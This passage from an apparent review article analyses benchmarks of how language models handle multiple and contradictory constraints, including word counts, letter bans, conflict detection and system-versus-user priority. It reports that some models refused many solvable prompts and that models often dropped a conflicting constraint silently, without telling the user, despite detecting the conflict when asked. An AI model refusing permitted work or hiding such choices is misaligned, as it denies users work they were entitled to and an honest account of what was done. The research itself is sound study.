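On CFBench, many of the eight leading models struggled with contradictory constraints. When Zhang and colleagues compared narrower types of constraint, all eight models did poorly on word counts, sentence counts and lexical constraints, which govern the choice of words. The models did better on the number of documents and on writing for a given audience. The prompts are in Chinese, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

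ConInstruct also found that models satisfied length constraints least often, by a clear margin. He and colleagues gave seven models 100 prompts without contradictions, each with constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. Because every prompt included all six types, the result can't be due to length constraints appearing in harder prompts. Vasileva reports a similar order for InFoBench, where models did best on content and style, less well on format, and worst on numbers and linguistic rules.

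GPT models judged the answers in all three benchmarks, which may exaggerate how much worse models do on length than on style. Wen and colleagues found that judges check numerical constraints more accurately than style, so a judge probably catches an extra sentence more easily than a lapse in tone. But models also do very badly on exact counts when Vasileva's verifiers check the answers, so the weakness on length is real, even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

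Results for lexical constraints differ between benchmarks. In CFBench, they are among the constraints models fail most, but the models Vasileva tested rarely failed to include or leave out a given word. The difference may come from the language, the age of the models, or how "lexical" is defined in each benchmark.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *XIFBench*, gave models the same prompts in six languages, including English and Swahili. In the three models they analysed by constraint type, changing the language reduced compliance least for format and numerical constraints and most for style and situation constraints. The numerical type excludes word counts because these depend on the language, so the result doesn't show that counting is easy. The size of the drop depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash met 93.3% of all requirements in English and 89.5% in Swahili, while Qwen-2.5-72B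 fell from 90.5% to 40.9%.

Purpura and colleagues built their benchmark, MOSAIC, around business writing such as marketing emails. In November 2025, they tested seven models, most of them small or no longer new. The table gives the lowest and highest rates for some of MOSAIC's 21 constraints.

| Constraint | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put the body in lists that use only dashes | 7.0% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 98.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
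| Reach a readability score of 70 to 80 | 41.7% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 80.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Avoid superlatives without evidence | 66.0% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 78.6% (Qwen3 8B) |
| Avoid given keywords | 74.8% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Include given keywords | 88.3% (DeepSeek-R1 8B) | 99.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Keep a given tone | 99.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99.95% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

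Avoiding unsupported superlatives was the only constraint on which no model reached 80%. To satisfy it, a model has to identify superlatives such as "the best" in its own output and check whether the text supports them.

Pass rates vary between models far more for dash lists than for any other constraint, but the low rates may partly result from the test itself. Prompts contain up to 20 constraints, one of which requires the whole answer to be in JSON. The verifier checks for a dash at the start of each line, so it could miss a list inside a JSON object.

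### Durable and fragile constraints

Vasileva's 36 constraint types allow the most detailed comparison. Her verifiers mark each answer pass or fail and also give it partial credit between 0 and 1. If a prompt asks for exactly 50 words, a 48-word answer fails but gets about 0.96 in partial credit. The rates below are averages over 15 models, up to GPT-5.5. The last column is average partial credit minus the pass rate, in percentage points.

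| Constraint | Pass rate alone | Pass rate with 1–12 constraints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% | 10 |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% | 16 |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% | 2 |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% | 3 |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% | 20 |
| Leave out a given letter | 47% | 51% | 49 |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% | 19 |
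| Keep every word within a range of lengths | 82% | 47% | 50 |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% | 20 |
| Never use the same word twice | 47% | 28% | 50 |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% | 34 |

The first two columns measure different weaknesses. Models easily produce an exact number of paragraphs when that is the only constraint, but fail more often when others are added. Leaving out a letter is hard even as the only constraint, and adding more barely makes it harder. Models still managed it 45% of the time in prompts with eight or more constraints. Vasileva calls both the letter ban and the word ban "immune" to added constraints, but a user could rely only on the word ban.

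Vasileva also sorts the 36 types into eight groups. With each added constraint, the structural group, which covers the number of words, sentences, paragraphs and lines, loses 7.3% of the rate it had alone. The lexical group, which covers particular words and letters, loses 3.6%. The structural loss is 2.0 times the lexical loss (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.3).

Constraints within the same group can differ widely, though. Spelling a word with the first letters of sentences counts as lexical, but its pass rate fell from 99% to 50%. The pass rate for exact sentence count, which this constraint depends on, fell about as far. The constraints whose pass rates held up are all ones a model can satisfy without keeping track of the whole text.

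The verifiers' errors in splitting text into sentences may also exaggerate the ratio, because most constraints that depend on sentence boundaries are outside the lexical group. Format constraints, however, are probably harder than they look. When a prompt asked for a certain number of code blocks, 82.4% of passing answers contained empty blocks.

### Why near misses are so common

Constraint W1 has the widest gap between partial and full compliance, with 78.6% partial credit and a pass rate of 28.4%. It requires every word in the answer to be different. The sentence "The delivery is ready for the supplier" fails because it contains "the" twice, although it has six different words out of seven. This definition comes from Vasileva's tables and the prompts. Her text once describes W1 as "counting words", but the exact word count is a separate constraint, S1.

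A constraint on every word gives a model many chances to fail. If a model has a 99.5% chance of avoiding a banned letter in each word, it has only a 47% chance of avoiding it throughout a 150-word answer (0.995¹⁵⁰). By contrast, a model can put a required word anywhere and needs to succeed only once. Near misses are rare with required words because the word is either there or not.

Vasileva takes a wide gap to mean that the model understood the constraint but failed to maintain it throughout the answer. This is plausible for word counts, but less so for some other types of constraint. An ordinary 100-word paragraph might contain about 70 different words. If partial credit is the share of words that are different, a model that ignored W1 would still get about 70%, not far below the reported average.

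Vasileva also finds that constraints with wider gaps degrade faster as prompts get longer, with a rank correlation of −0.584. But the rate at which models meet a constraint on its own predicts degradation almost as well (0.566), and with only 36 types the difference means little. The letter ban is an exception to the pattern. It has one of the widest gaps, but models still met it at 95% of the original rate in long prompts, even though Vasileva's text lists it among the fastest to degrade.

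MOSAIC can count a constraint as met when an answer only partly follows it. The passing score is 0.5, so an answer passes the dash-list constraint if half of its lines begin with a dash. For the same reason, seven models' near-perfect results on keeping sentences to 25 words or fewer don't show that every sentence met the limit. A judge model rates tone and other matters of meaning from 0 to 10, and a 5, which means "neutral", is enough to pass. This helps explain why pass rates for tone are close to 100%.

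### Exact counts, ranges and long targets

Vasileva's word-count prompts ask for short texts of 40 to 60 words, but models hit the exact number at most 15% of the time on average. Exact character counts were harder. Models met them 4.5% of the time in prompts with eight or more constraints, and Grok 4.1 never met one, even when it was the only constraint.

A model can have a good sense of length and still rarely hit an exact count. If a model aims for 50 words and is equally likely to produce any number from 47 to 53, it will satisfy "exactly 50 words" one time in seven and "47 to 53 words" every time. Length scores therefore depend heavily on how much tolerance the constraints allow. When a benchmark mixes limits such as "under 500 words" with exact targets, the proportion of each can raise or lower a model's score without any change in its ability.

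Larger units of text are easier for models to count. When a count was the only constraint, models wrote the right number of sentences and paragraphs every time and the right number of bullet points 99% of the time. The required counts are small, and line breaks or list markers show where each paragraph or item begins.

Another of Vasileva's constraints requires the word count to be divisible by a given number. Models met it 24% of the time when it was the only constraint. A random word count is divisible by four 25% of the time and by five 20% of the time, so if the divisors were around that size, the models did little better than chance.

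The hardest test in the table asks for the sentence "This text contains exactly N words" with the correct number in place of N. A model that writes this sentence first has to choose a length and then match it exactly. If it writes the sentence last, it has to count all the words before it plus those in the sentence itself. The 22% success rate probably reflects both difficulties.

Long targets bring a different problem. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested 26 models on length targets from 16 to 8,192 words in English and Chinese. Most followed short targets reasonably well but did much worse beyond a certain length, often stopping far too early. Reasoning models did best. A model that writes 3,000 words when a user wants 8,000 has finished the piece at a length that seemed natural, rather than miscounted by a few words, so better counting alone might not fix the problem.

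Exact pass rates for word limits are of little use for long texts. A report that runs 20 words over an 8,000-word limit is 0.25% too long, while a notice that runs 20 words over a 50-word limit is 40% too long. A percentage error describes both cases better than a pass or fail, unless another program will enforce the limit.

### Why "do not use X" sometimes fails

Banning a word is one of the easiest constraints in Vasileva's test, and banning a letter is one of the harder ones, mostly because of how often the banned item would otherwise appear. An essay on solar power may never need the word "urgent". But a letter that makes up 4% of English text, such as "d", appears in roughly one word in six, so the model has to find an alternative in almost every sentence. It can't use many common words, including "and", "would" and nearly every regular past tense.

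A banned word is harder to avoid when it is closely tied to the topic. In MOSAIC, a prompt can ask for a marketing email about a smartphone and ban keywords such as "camera" and "display", even though the product description in the same prompt uses them. Llama 3.3 70B passed this type of constraint 80.9% of the time and Mixtral 74.8%. MOSAIC counts an answer as passing even if it leaves out only half of the banned keywords, so stricter scoring would probably lower these rates.

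These failures don't show that models are generally worse at prohibitions than at requirements. Four of the seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested avoided keywords less reliably than they included them. The other three, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were better at avoiding keywords.

The em dash is the best-known everyday case. ChatGPT users complained for a long time that it kept using em dashes after they had told it to stop. As with a ban on a letter, almost any sentence offers a chance to break the ban. If a model uses a dash in only 2% of sentences, a 20-sentence answer has a 33% chance of containing at least one. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed the ban if users put it in their custom instructions, the standing preferences that apply to all their chats. He gave no figures, so the announcement doesn't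 show how often ChatGPT still breaks the ban.

Some apparent violations occur because a model repeats a banned word when saying that it avoided it. For example, a model might write an email without "urgent" and then add, "I have left out the word 'urgent', as requested." A verifier that checks the whole reply would mark this as a violation. In an audit of an earlier version of her benchmark, Vasileva found 3,721 wrong verdicts caused by such notes. The answer tags in the current version largely prevent these errors.

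### Models that refused to try

A low pass rate can also hide refusals. Vasileva sorted 5,267 failures on the letter ban by cause. In the table, "slips" are answers in which the model tried to follow the ban but used the letter anyway, and "restated the rule" means the model used the letter while describing the ban.

| Model | Failures | Slips | Refusals | Restated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
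| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 50 | 443 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 397 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 28 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 76 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 511 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B failed about equally often, but for different reasons. In 90% of its failures, GPT-5.2 explained that it couldn't meet the constraints and used the banned letter in the explanation. All of Llama's failures were attempts at the task that included the banned letter. Pass rates alone would make the two models look equally bad at avoiding letters.

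It is unclear how well GPT-5.2 would have done on the prompts it refused, and it may have refused mainly the hardest ones. But many of the refusals were probably mistaken, because Vasileva had removed impossible combinations from her ordinary prompts, and GPT-5.5 failed far less often. A refusal is easier for a user to notice than one forbidden letter in the ninth line of a text.

### What causes these failures?

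One common explanation is that models process text as tokens, not letters. A model that handles "delivery" as a single token doesn't receive its eight letters as separate inputs. This fits the poor results on constraints that ban a letter or require an exact character count.

Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though. When the only constraint was that the first letters of sentences had to spell a word, models succeeded 99% of the time, so they know which letters words begin with. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed the letter ban 77 times and Llama 3.1 405B failed it 511 times, although both work with tokens. Models also often repeated words when told not to, and avoiding repetition requires little knowledge of spelling.

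A second explanation is that models have no reliable running count. They produce one token after another and have to work out from the existing text how much they have written. This fits the contrast between five sentences, which are easy to count, and 50 words, which are not. But the limit isn't absolute. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints that stood alone. If the 36 types appeared equally often, it met even its worst type at least about 42% of the time, well above the average for the hardest types. It may have drafted and counted before answering.

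The third explanation is that models commit to wording too early. Two of Vasileva's constraints require spelling out a word with initial letters, one using the first word of each sentence and the other using the last. When no other constraint applied, models met the first 99% of the time and the second only 39%. The spelling is equally difficult in both, but to end a sentence on a word that starts with "k", a model has to write the whole sentence so that it leads to that word. Models succeeded 86% of the time when each sentence had to begin with the last word of the one before, which only requires using text already written.

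Vasileva offers more evidence for early commitment. In 70.6% of the answers that broke the letter ban, the first forbidden letter came in the first fifth of the answer, typically about 8% of the way in. She concludes that models use the letter almost immediately or not at all. But an answer with eight or nine forbidden letters scattered at random would typically have its first one at about the same place, so the position of the first letter alone can't distinguish an early mistake from mistakes throughout. Planning made no difference in her test, which suggests that telling a model to think ahead isn't enough to prevent the problem.

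None of these tests changes how a model divides text into tokens or gives it a working counter, so they provide only indirect evidence about the first two explanations. *Attend to the Active* (2026), a study that Vasileva describes, found that models spread their attention over all the subtasks in a prompt, including those that don't matter at that point in the answer. Steering attention toward the relevant subtask raised performance by 6 to 10 percentage points without retraining. That supports distraction as one cause of failure in long prompts, but it doesn't explain why a ban on a single letter is hard when it is the only constraint.

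## What do models do when constraints contradict one another?

Suppose the office manager adds a last line to the prompt, "The email must have at least eight sentences", forgetting the earlier request for exactly five. The prompt now has six constraints, and no email can meet more than five of them. A model could ask which length the manager wants, pick one and say so, or pick one and say nothing.

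The usual scores favor saying nothing. The table shows how they would treat three replies if a verifier counted the sentences in the whole reply:

| Reply | Constraints met | Strict measure | CFBench's priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good five-sentence email, with no comment | 5 of 6 | Fail | Pass |
| The same email, plus a sentence explaining the choice of length | 4 of 6 | Fail | Fail |
| A polite question about the length, and no email | 2 of 6 | Fail | Fail |

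With its explanation, the second reply is six sentences long, so it meets neither length requirement. The question meets only the requirements to use a formal tone and avoid the word "urgent". All three replies get the same score on the strict measure, and the least informative one scores highest on the other two.

### Deciding what counts as right

Contradictory constraints are one of CFBench's ten types. Zhang and colleagues say they are common in online logs and easy to overlook, but their appendix describes no separate way of scoring them. GPT-4o grades answers against a checklist, as it does for any other prompt, so the result depends on how the annotator worded the items. For the quatrain of 1,000 words, an item could require the answer to have 1,000 words or to point out the contradiction, and the same answer could pass one version and fail the other.

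The easy set has 90 contradictory constraints, yet DeepSeek-R1 failed the strict measure on only 63 of the 500 easy prompts. At most 63 of those prompts can therefore have a checklist that is impossible to complete, unless GPT-4o passed answers it should have failed. So either some prompts contain several of the 90 constraints, or a sensible response to the contradiction earns credit on some checklists. The finding that many models struggled with contradictory constraints is hard to interpret, because the models may have overlooked the contradictions or the checklists may have been impossible to complete.

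*VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about videos, scores whether a model recognizes contradictory constraints. In 100 of its prompts, two or three constraints can't all be satisfied together. A reply gets credit if it explicitly says so, and a stricter score requires it to identify every conflict. Of 1,000 replies, 60 met the first standard and 54 met the second. In most of the others, the model satisfied a convenient subset of the constraints and ignored the rest. Eight replies suggested a way to repair the instruction.

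*OctoBench* includes conflicting instructions but does not treat either side as correct. When a coding agent's system prompt bans emoji and the user asks for them, for example, a judge model records whether the agent followed the system prompt or the user.

An evaluator also has to decide which prompts contain a real contradiction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) accepts only pairs of constraints that no reply could satisfy together, such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French", and excludes constraints too vague to have a clear opposite. This makes scoring more reliable, but it also excludes requests such as a "brief" email of 150 to 200 words, which the user may or may not see as contradictory.

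### Finding a conflict when asked to look

ConInstruct (He et al., November 2025) separately tests whether models can find conflicts between constraints and what they do about them. The researchers wrote 100 requests for emails, plans, stories, reviews, articles and answers to questions. GPT-4o added six types of constraint to each request, then wrote new constraints that contradicted the first ones. Two annotators corrected the results and a third checked them.

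The 864 conflicts are of nine kinds. In six, two constraints of the same type conflict, such as two lengths. In the other three, a required phrase conflicts with a keyword, content or style constraint. Some conflicts are obvious, such as a prompt that asks for both the first and the second person. Others are harder to spot, such as a prompt that asks for five paragraphs of at least 80 words each within a 300-word limit, or one that requires the text to open with "Embark on an unforgettable journey" but bans "unforgettable".

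In the detection test, a model read a prompt, explained its reasoning and answered yes or no to whether any constraints conflicted. For most kinds of conflict, half of the 200 prompts contained one conflict and half contained none. He and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which in this test is:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a prompt whose conflict the model detects, and a false alarm is a conflict-free prompt that it flags. A model that flagged every prompt would have 100 hits and 100 false alarms and would score 67% (200/300), which looks respectable.

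DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average at 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.3%. The same 100 conflict-free prompts appear in the test for every kind of conflict, so the published scores make it possible to work out roughly how many conflicts each model found and how many false alarms it raised. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 88.5% on five kinds, for example, which corresponds to 100 hits and 26 false alarms (200/226). The same 26 false alarms also fit its other four scores. The last two columns are estimates made this way:

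| Model | Average F1 | Conflicts found | False alarms per 100 conflict-free prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 91.5% | 92% | 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 99% | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 86% | 9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 84.9% | 85% | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% | 64% | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.1% | 99% | 72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.1% | 99% | 91 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet found more of the conflicts, but DeepSeek-R1 leads because it raised fewer false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash reported a conflict in nearly every case. Some of the false alarms may be justified, since prompts this dense could contain tensions that the annotators missed.

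Conflicts between different types of constraint were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected an average of 92.7% of conflicts within one type and 74.6% of conflicts between types. It detected only about 47 of the 100 conflicts between a keyword and a phrase, such as when a prompt bans a word but requires a longer phrase that contains it.

### Answering without mentioning the conflict

He and colleagues then gave six models prompts with one to six conflicts and asked only for the answer. GPT-4o labeled each of the 3,600 replies by whether the model ignored the conflict, asked the user about it, resolved it openly, or refused for another reason. The researchers checked 400 of the labels by hand and agreed with 98%.

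When a prompt had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised conflicts most often of the six models, but in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and explaining its own choice in 9%. Yet it had found about 99% of single conflicts when asked to look for them.

Some models mentioned problems more often when prompts contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned a problem in 32% of replies to prompts with one or two conflicts and in 64% with five or six. Qwen2.5-32B did not follow this pattern. It detected a conflict in nearly every prompt that had more than two, but when GPT-4o checked a sample of 100 of Qwen's ordinary replies, it found none that mentioned a conflict.

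Whether a reply resolves a conflict silently or openly is partly a matter of judgment. GPT-4o classified 24% of a sample of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies as acknowledging a conflict, while Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 46% that way. Human labels were closer to GPT-4o's.

The gap between detection and disclosure probably arises partly because the detection prompt tells the model to look for conflicts, whereas an ordinary prompt directs it to the task. Training may also contribute. If developers use scores like those in the first table as rewards, a model gets a higher reward for answering without mentioning the conflict than for asking about it.

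### What it costs to tell models to ask

One possible remedy is to add an instruction to every prompt telling the model to check for conflicts first, carry out the task if there are none, and otherwise stop and ask. He and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts with one conflict and 100 with none.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the instruction | Asked about a real conflict, with the instruction | Asked when there was no conflict, with the instruction |
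|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The instruction worked, but the false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than in this balanced test. If one prompt in ten contained a contradiction, then out of 100 prompts, GPT-4o would ask about nearly all of the ten real conflicts, but also about 36 prompts that had none. About four in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

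Checking for conflicts in a separate step might help. GPT-4o raised about 13 false alarms per 100 prompts when it only had to judge whether there was a conflict, compared with 40 when it also had to do the task. But it also missed more real conflicts in the separate check, and if one prompt in ten had a conflict, more than half of its alarms would still be false.

### Which constraint gives way

When a model doesn't mention a conflict, the order of the constraints may help the user predict which one it will follow. In tests by He and colleagues, models were more likely to follow whichever constraint came later. The conflicts were over content, keywords and phrases, and the new constraint came before the original one in one set of prompts and after it in another.

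Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found the opposite. They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families on pairs of short conflicting instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same piece of code. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when each had its own message. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of these replies flagged the conflict or hedged.

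The two studies used different models and built their prompts differently. ConInstruct's constraints are part of a long paragraph of requirements, while Laddha and colleagues labeled their lines by source, such as the user or a saved note. Either difference could explain the reversal, so putting the more important constraint last is not a reliable way to get a model to follow it.

Vasileva looked at which constraints models still meet when they cannot meet all of them. In addition to solvable prompts, Constraint Saturation Evaluation has 444 impossible ones, each with a proof that no answer can meet every constraint. None of the 15 models passed any of the impossible prompts, which is some reassurance that the verifiers work. The models met 28.2% of the individual constraints on these prompts, compared with 42.8% on the solvable ones.

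Some of the impossible prompts contain two constraints that directly contradict each other. The table shows how often models met each constraint in these prompts and how often they met it when it was the only constraint in a solvable prompt.

| Constraint met more often | In conflict | Alone | Constraint met less often | In conflict | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include given words, such as "telephone" | 73–100% | 98% | Avoid a letter in those words, such as "e" | 0–7% | 47% |
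| Use no digits | 84–91% | 99% | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% | 49% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% | 87% | Change sentence length in one direction only | 7% | 52% |
| Put a list of animals in the right order, all with "r" in their names | 33% | 65% | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% | 47% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% | 86% | Never use the same word twice | 2% | 47% |

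Vasileva draws three rules from results like those in the first three rows: models prioritize including something concrete over avoiding something abstract, prohibitions over requirements, and natural structure over imposed structure. For the last two rows, she suggests that a model keeps the constraint that took more planning, a kind of sunk-cost effect. She notes that each of these two rows is based on only three prompts.

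The apparent preferences may mostly be differences in difficulty, a simpler explanation that fits all five rows. In each row, the constraint that models satisfied is the one they meet more often when it is given alone. The verifiers don't show whether a model gave up on a constraint or tried and failed. For example, a model that left out "telephone" to avoid the letter "e" would get credit for the letter ban only if it also avoided "e" in every other word.

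The results are similar for the other impossible prompts. In 389 of the 444, the prompt has a large set of constraints that can't all hold, so the model can satisfy only some of them. Models followed bans on a word 90% to 100% of the time, but met exact word counts only 2% to 7% of the time and exact character counts 0% to 7%. Vasileva treats this as a second pattern because models drop the hardest constraints first here, but difficulty explains both patterns.

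As a result, the model may drop the constraint that matters most to the user. If a text has to fit a form that accepts exactly 200 characters, the length matters more than avoiding a banned word, but the model will probably miss the length.

### Conflicting roles

Contradictions can also concern how a model should behave. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave models two opposing roles in one system prompt, with equal standing and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs of roles include a thrifty buyer and a seller on commission, and a risk-taker and a risk-avoider. The models then did ordinary tasks, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. Separately, the researchers asked the models whether the two roles were compatible.

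| What the reply said about the roles | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| They are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| There is some tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing about a conflict | 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, the models raised a conflict in 96% of replies, but half of their answers to the tasks never mentioned one. The study dates from November 2026, but its five models are small or mid-tier (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), so the result may not hold for leading models.

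The 96% may also overstate how well the models recognize conflicts. All eight role pairs are opposed, so the figure doesn't measure how often the models would report tension between compatible roles. Gemini 1.5 Flash's results in ConInstruct show that a model can find nearly every conflict if it also reports conflicts where there are none. Opposing roles also don't always exclude each other, as two different required sentence counts do. An adviser can be both helpful and cautious, and some tasks may give a model little reason to mention the difference.

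When both roles applied, models took one side in 45% of answers, blended the two in 30%, spoke for each in turn in 23%, and declined to answer or asked which role to take in 2%. The judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 35% of the blended answers as closer to one role than the other, and a second judge, GLM-5.2, rated 54% that way. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the blended answers leaned toward the buyer. A user reading a blended answer might think that it gave both sides equal weight even when it favored one.

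The wording of the system prompt changed how the models dealt with the conflict. The models more often answered for each persona in turn when the prompt presented two separate personas, and more often took a side when it merged the traits into one description. The order of the roles made little difference.

### When an operator and a user disagree

Conflicts between an operator (the business that deploys a model and writes its system prompt) and a user are easier to score, because the operator's instruction normally takes priority. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues put one constraint in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. Six models from 2024 met 75% to 91% of these constraints when there was no conflict, but on average they obeyed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of conflicts.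 In the basic version of the test, they acknowledged the conflict in 0.1% to 20.3% of replies. Newer results are better but uneven. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin tested 32 model configurations, which upheld the system prompt against the user 84.6% of the time on average. Their test also covers matters such as confidential data and forbidden tools, so some of the rise since 2025 may come from the change of test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) divides eight models into some that favor the system prompt, some that favor the user and some for which it makes no difference which of the two an instruction comes from. Laddha and colleagues also found that models differ. In most conflicts between a policy at the start of the system prompt and later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines, whereas gpt-oss followed the policy in most of the cases where it acted.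 Models used as judges can get these conflicts wrong too. Wen and colleagues found that judges tended to prefer answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt, and that most did significantly worse than random guessing on a set of prompts where such conflicts were frequent.

### When a model should ask

He and colleagues consider asking the user the best response to a contradiction, because it leaves the decision with the user. The case for asking is strongest when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. If the office manager's prompt gave two delivery dates, 14 March and 21 March, the model could not tell from the prompt which was right, and if it guessed, the supplier might act on the wrong date.

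Asking about two conflicting sentence counts, by contrast, would delay the email for little benefit, because either version would do its job. Sometimes the prompt also suggests which instruction to follow, as when a later line clearly corrects an earlier one. In automated work, there may be nobody to ask, and a program that expects JSON would reject a question as badly formatted output.

Models can also be wrong about what is impossible. GPT-5.2 often refused solvable prompts in Vasileva's test, so making models more willing to object would not always help users.

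For most written answers, it is probably best for the model to pick one reading, complete the task and add a short note about its choice. The user gets an answer without another exchange and can correct a wrong choice in one reply, which is no more work than answering a clarifying question. This works less well if the user is likely to miss the note, if the answer immediately triggers an action, or if the task takes hours. None of the tests above measured which response users prefer.

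Users can also prevent some silent choices by stating their priorities. Geng and colleagues tried numbering the two constraints and telling the model which to follow if they conflicted. When the user's message included this guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the preferred constraint 77.7% of the time, up from 20.3% when the constraint had priority only because it was in the system prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate rose from 14.2% to 79.7%. But this helps only users who suspect that their constraints may conflict, and the office manager had forgotten the first sentence count.

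A fairer scoring method for contradictory prompts would set aside the conflicting constraints and check the others as usual. In the office manager's prompt, the others are the date, the order number, the tone and the ban on "urgent". Both versions of the five-sentence email meet all four, and the one with the note would get separate credit for correctly naming the conflict. Geng and colleagues already remove such notes before checking an answer, so that a note can't break a sentence limit. If the model asks a question instead, the evaluator could answer it and score the email that follows. The test would also need matching prompts without a conflict, as in ConInstruct, because otherwise a model could get full credit by objecting to every prompt.

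## Do scores hold when constraints are reworded, reordered or new?

Models score much lower on kinds of constraint they were not trained on, and can score much lower when a familiar constraint is reworded. Reordering the constraints in a single prompt has a smaller effect, raising scores for some models and lowering them for others.

### Constraints outside IFEval's 25 types

The 58 constraint types in IFBench cover counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying from the prompt and a mixed "custom" group. One type requires every Nth word to be in French, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the constraints from language model users and wrote others to cover basic skills. They added the constraints to 300 unpublished requests from real chatbot conversations, so models could not have trained on those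 requests.

Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench in 2025, which Pyatkin and colleagues attribute to overfitting on IFEval's 25 constraint types. Low scores alone don't prove this, because the researchers also chose constraints meant to be challenging. For example, writing a text with a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than writing one without commas, even for a model trained on neither.

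Their training experiments are better evidence. In separate runs, they trained a model on 29 new types of constraint plus 5 to 25 of IFEval's own. Including all of IFEval's types gave the best IFEval score, but the number included made little difference on IFBench. A developer can therefore raise a model's IFEval score without making it much better at following constraints in general. At least one developer, Nvidia, has trained on IFEval's types. Its technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes combining them with synthetic instructions to make training data.

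Even changing the numbers in a constraint can lower scores. A model trained on prompts with limits of 20 to 40 sentences, for example, did consistently worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

### Does training on varied constraints carry over?

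Pyatkin and colleagues also tested a remedy, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that passed. The training prompts used the 29 new types and IFEval's 25, but none of IFBench's 58. The table shows scores before and after RLVR for three small models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

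| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models improved more on the unseen constraints than on the ones they had practised, partly because they had more room to improve there. But Tülu still failed more than half of IFBench after training. Its pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on the "words" group but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting. The training also made the models worse at answering the request itself.

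Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, although IFBench's own prompts have at most two. The researchers also trained Tülu on the same prompts with either RLVR or DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. RLVR led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), so most of its advantage in this comparison was on constraints the model had practised.

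*VerIF* (2025) gives separate evidence of transfer to new types of constraint. Its training data covered only five types (length, keywords, format, content and style), but the model improved in most of IFEval's categories, including some outside those five. It improved more on the types it was trained on.

### Where the scores stand in late 2026

IFEval no longer distinguishes between good models. GPT-5 scored 95.9% in 2025, and by June 2026 the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed 95.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Different groups may have run these tests with different settings, so a one-point difference is not meaningful.

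After about a year, IFBench no longer distinguished leading models well enough for Artificial Analysis (2026), which removed it in June 2026 from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models. The company still runs the test on new models. In November 2026, the top three were Grok 4.3 at 83.3% and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. The test has 300 prompts, so a gap of 0.4 points is about one prompt, and chance alone could move any of these scores by about four points either way.

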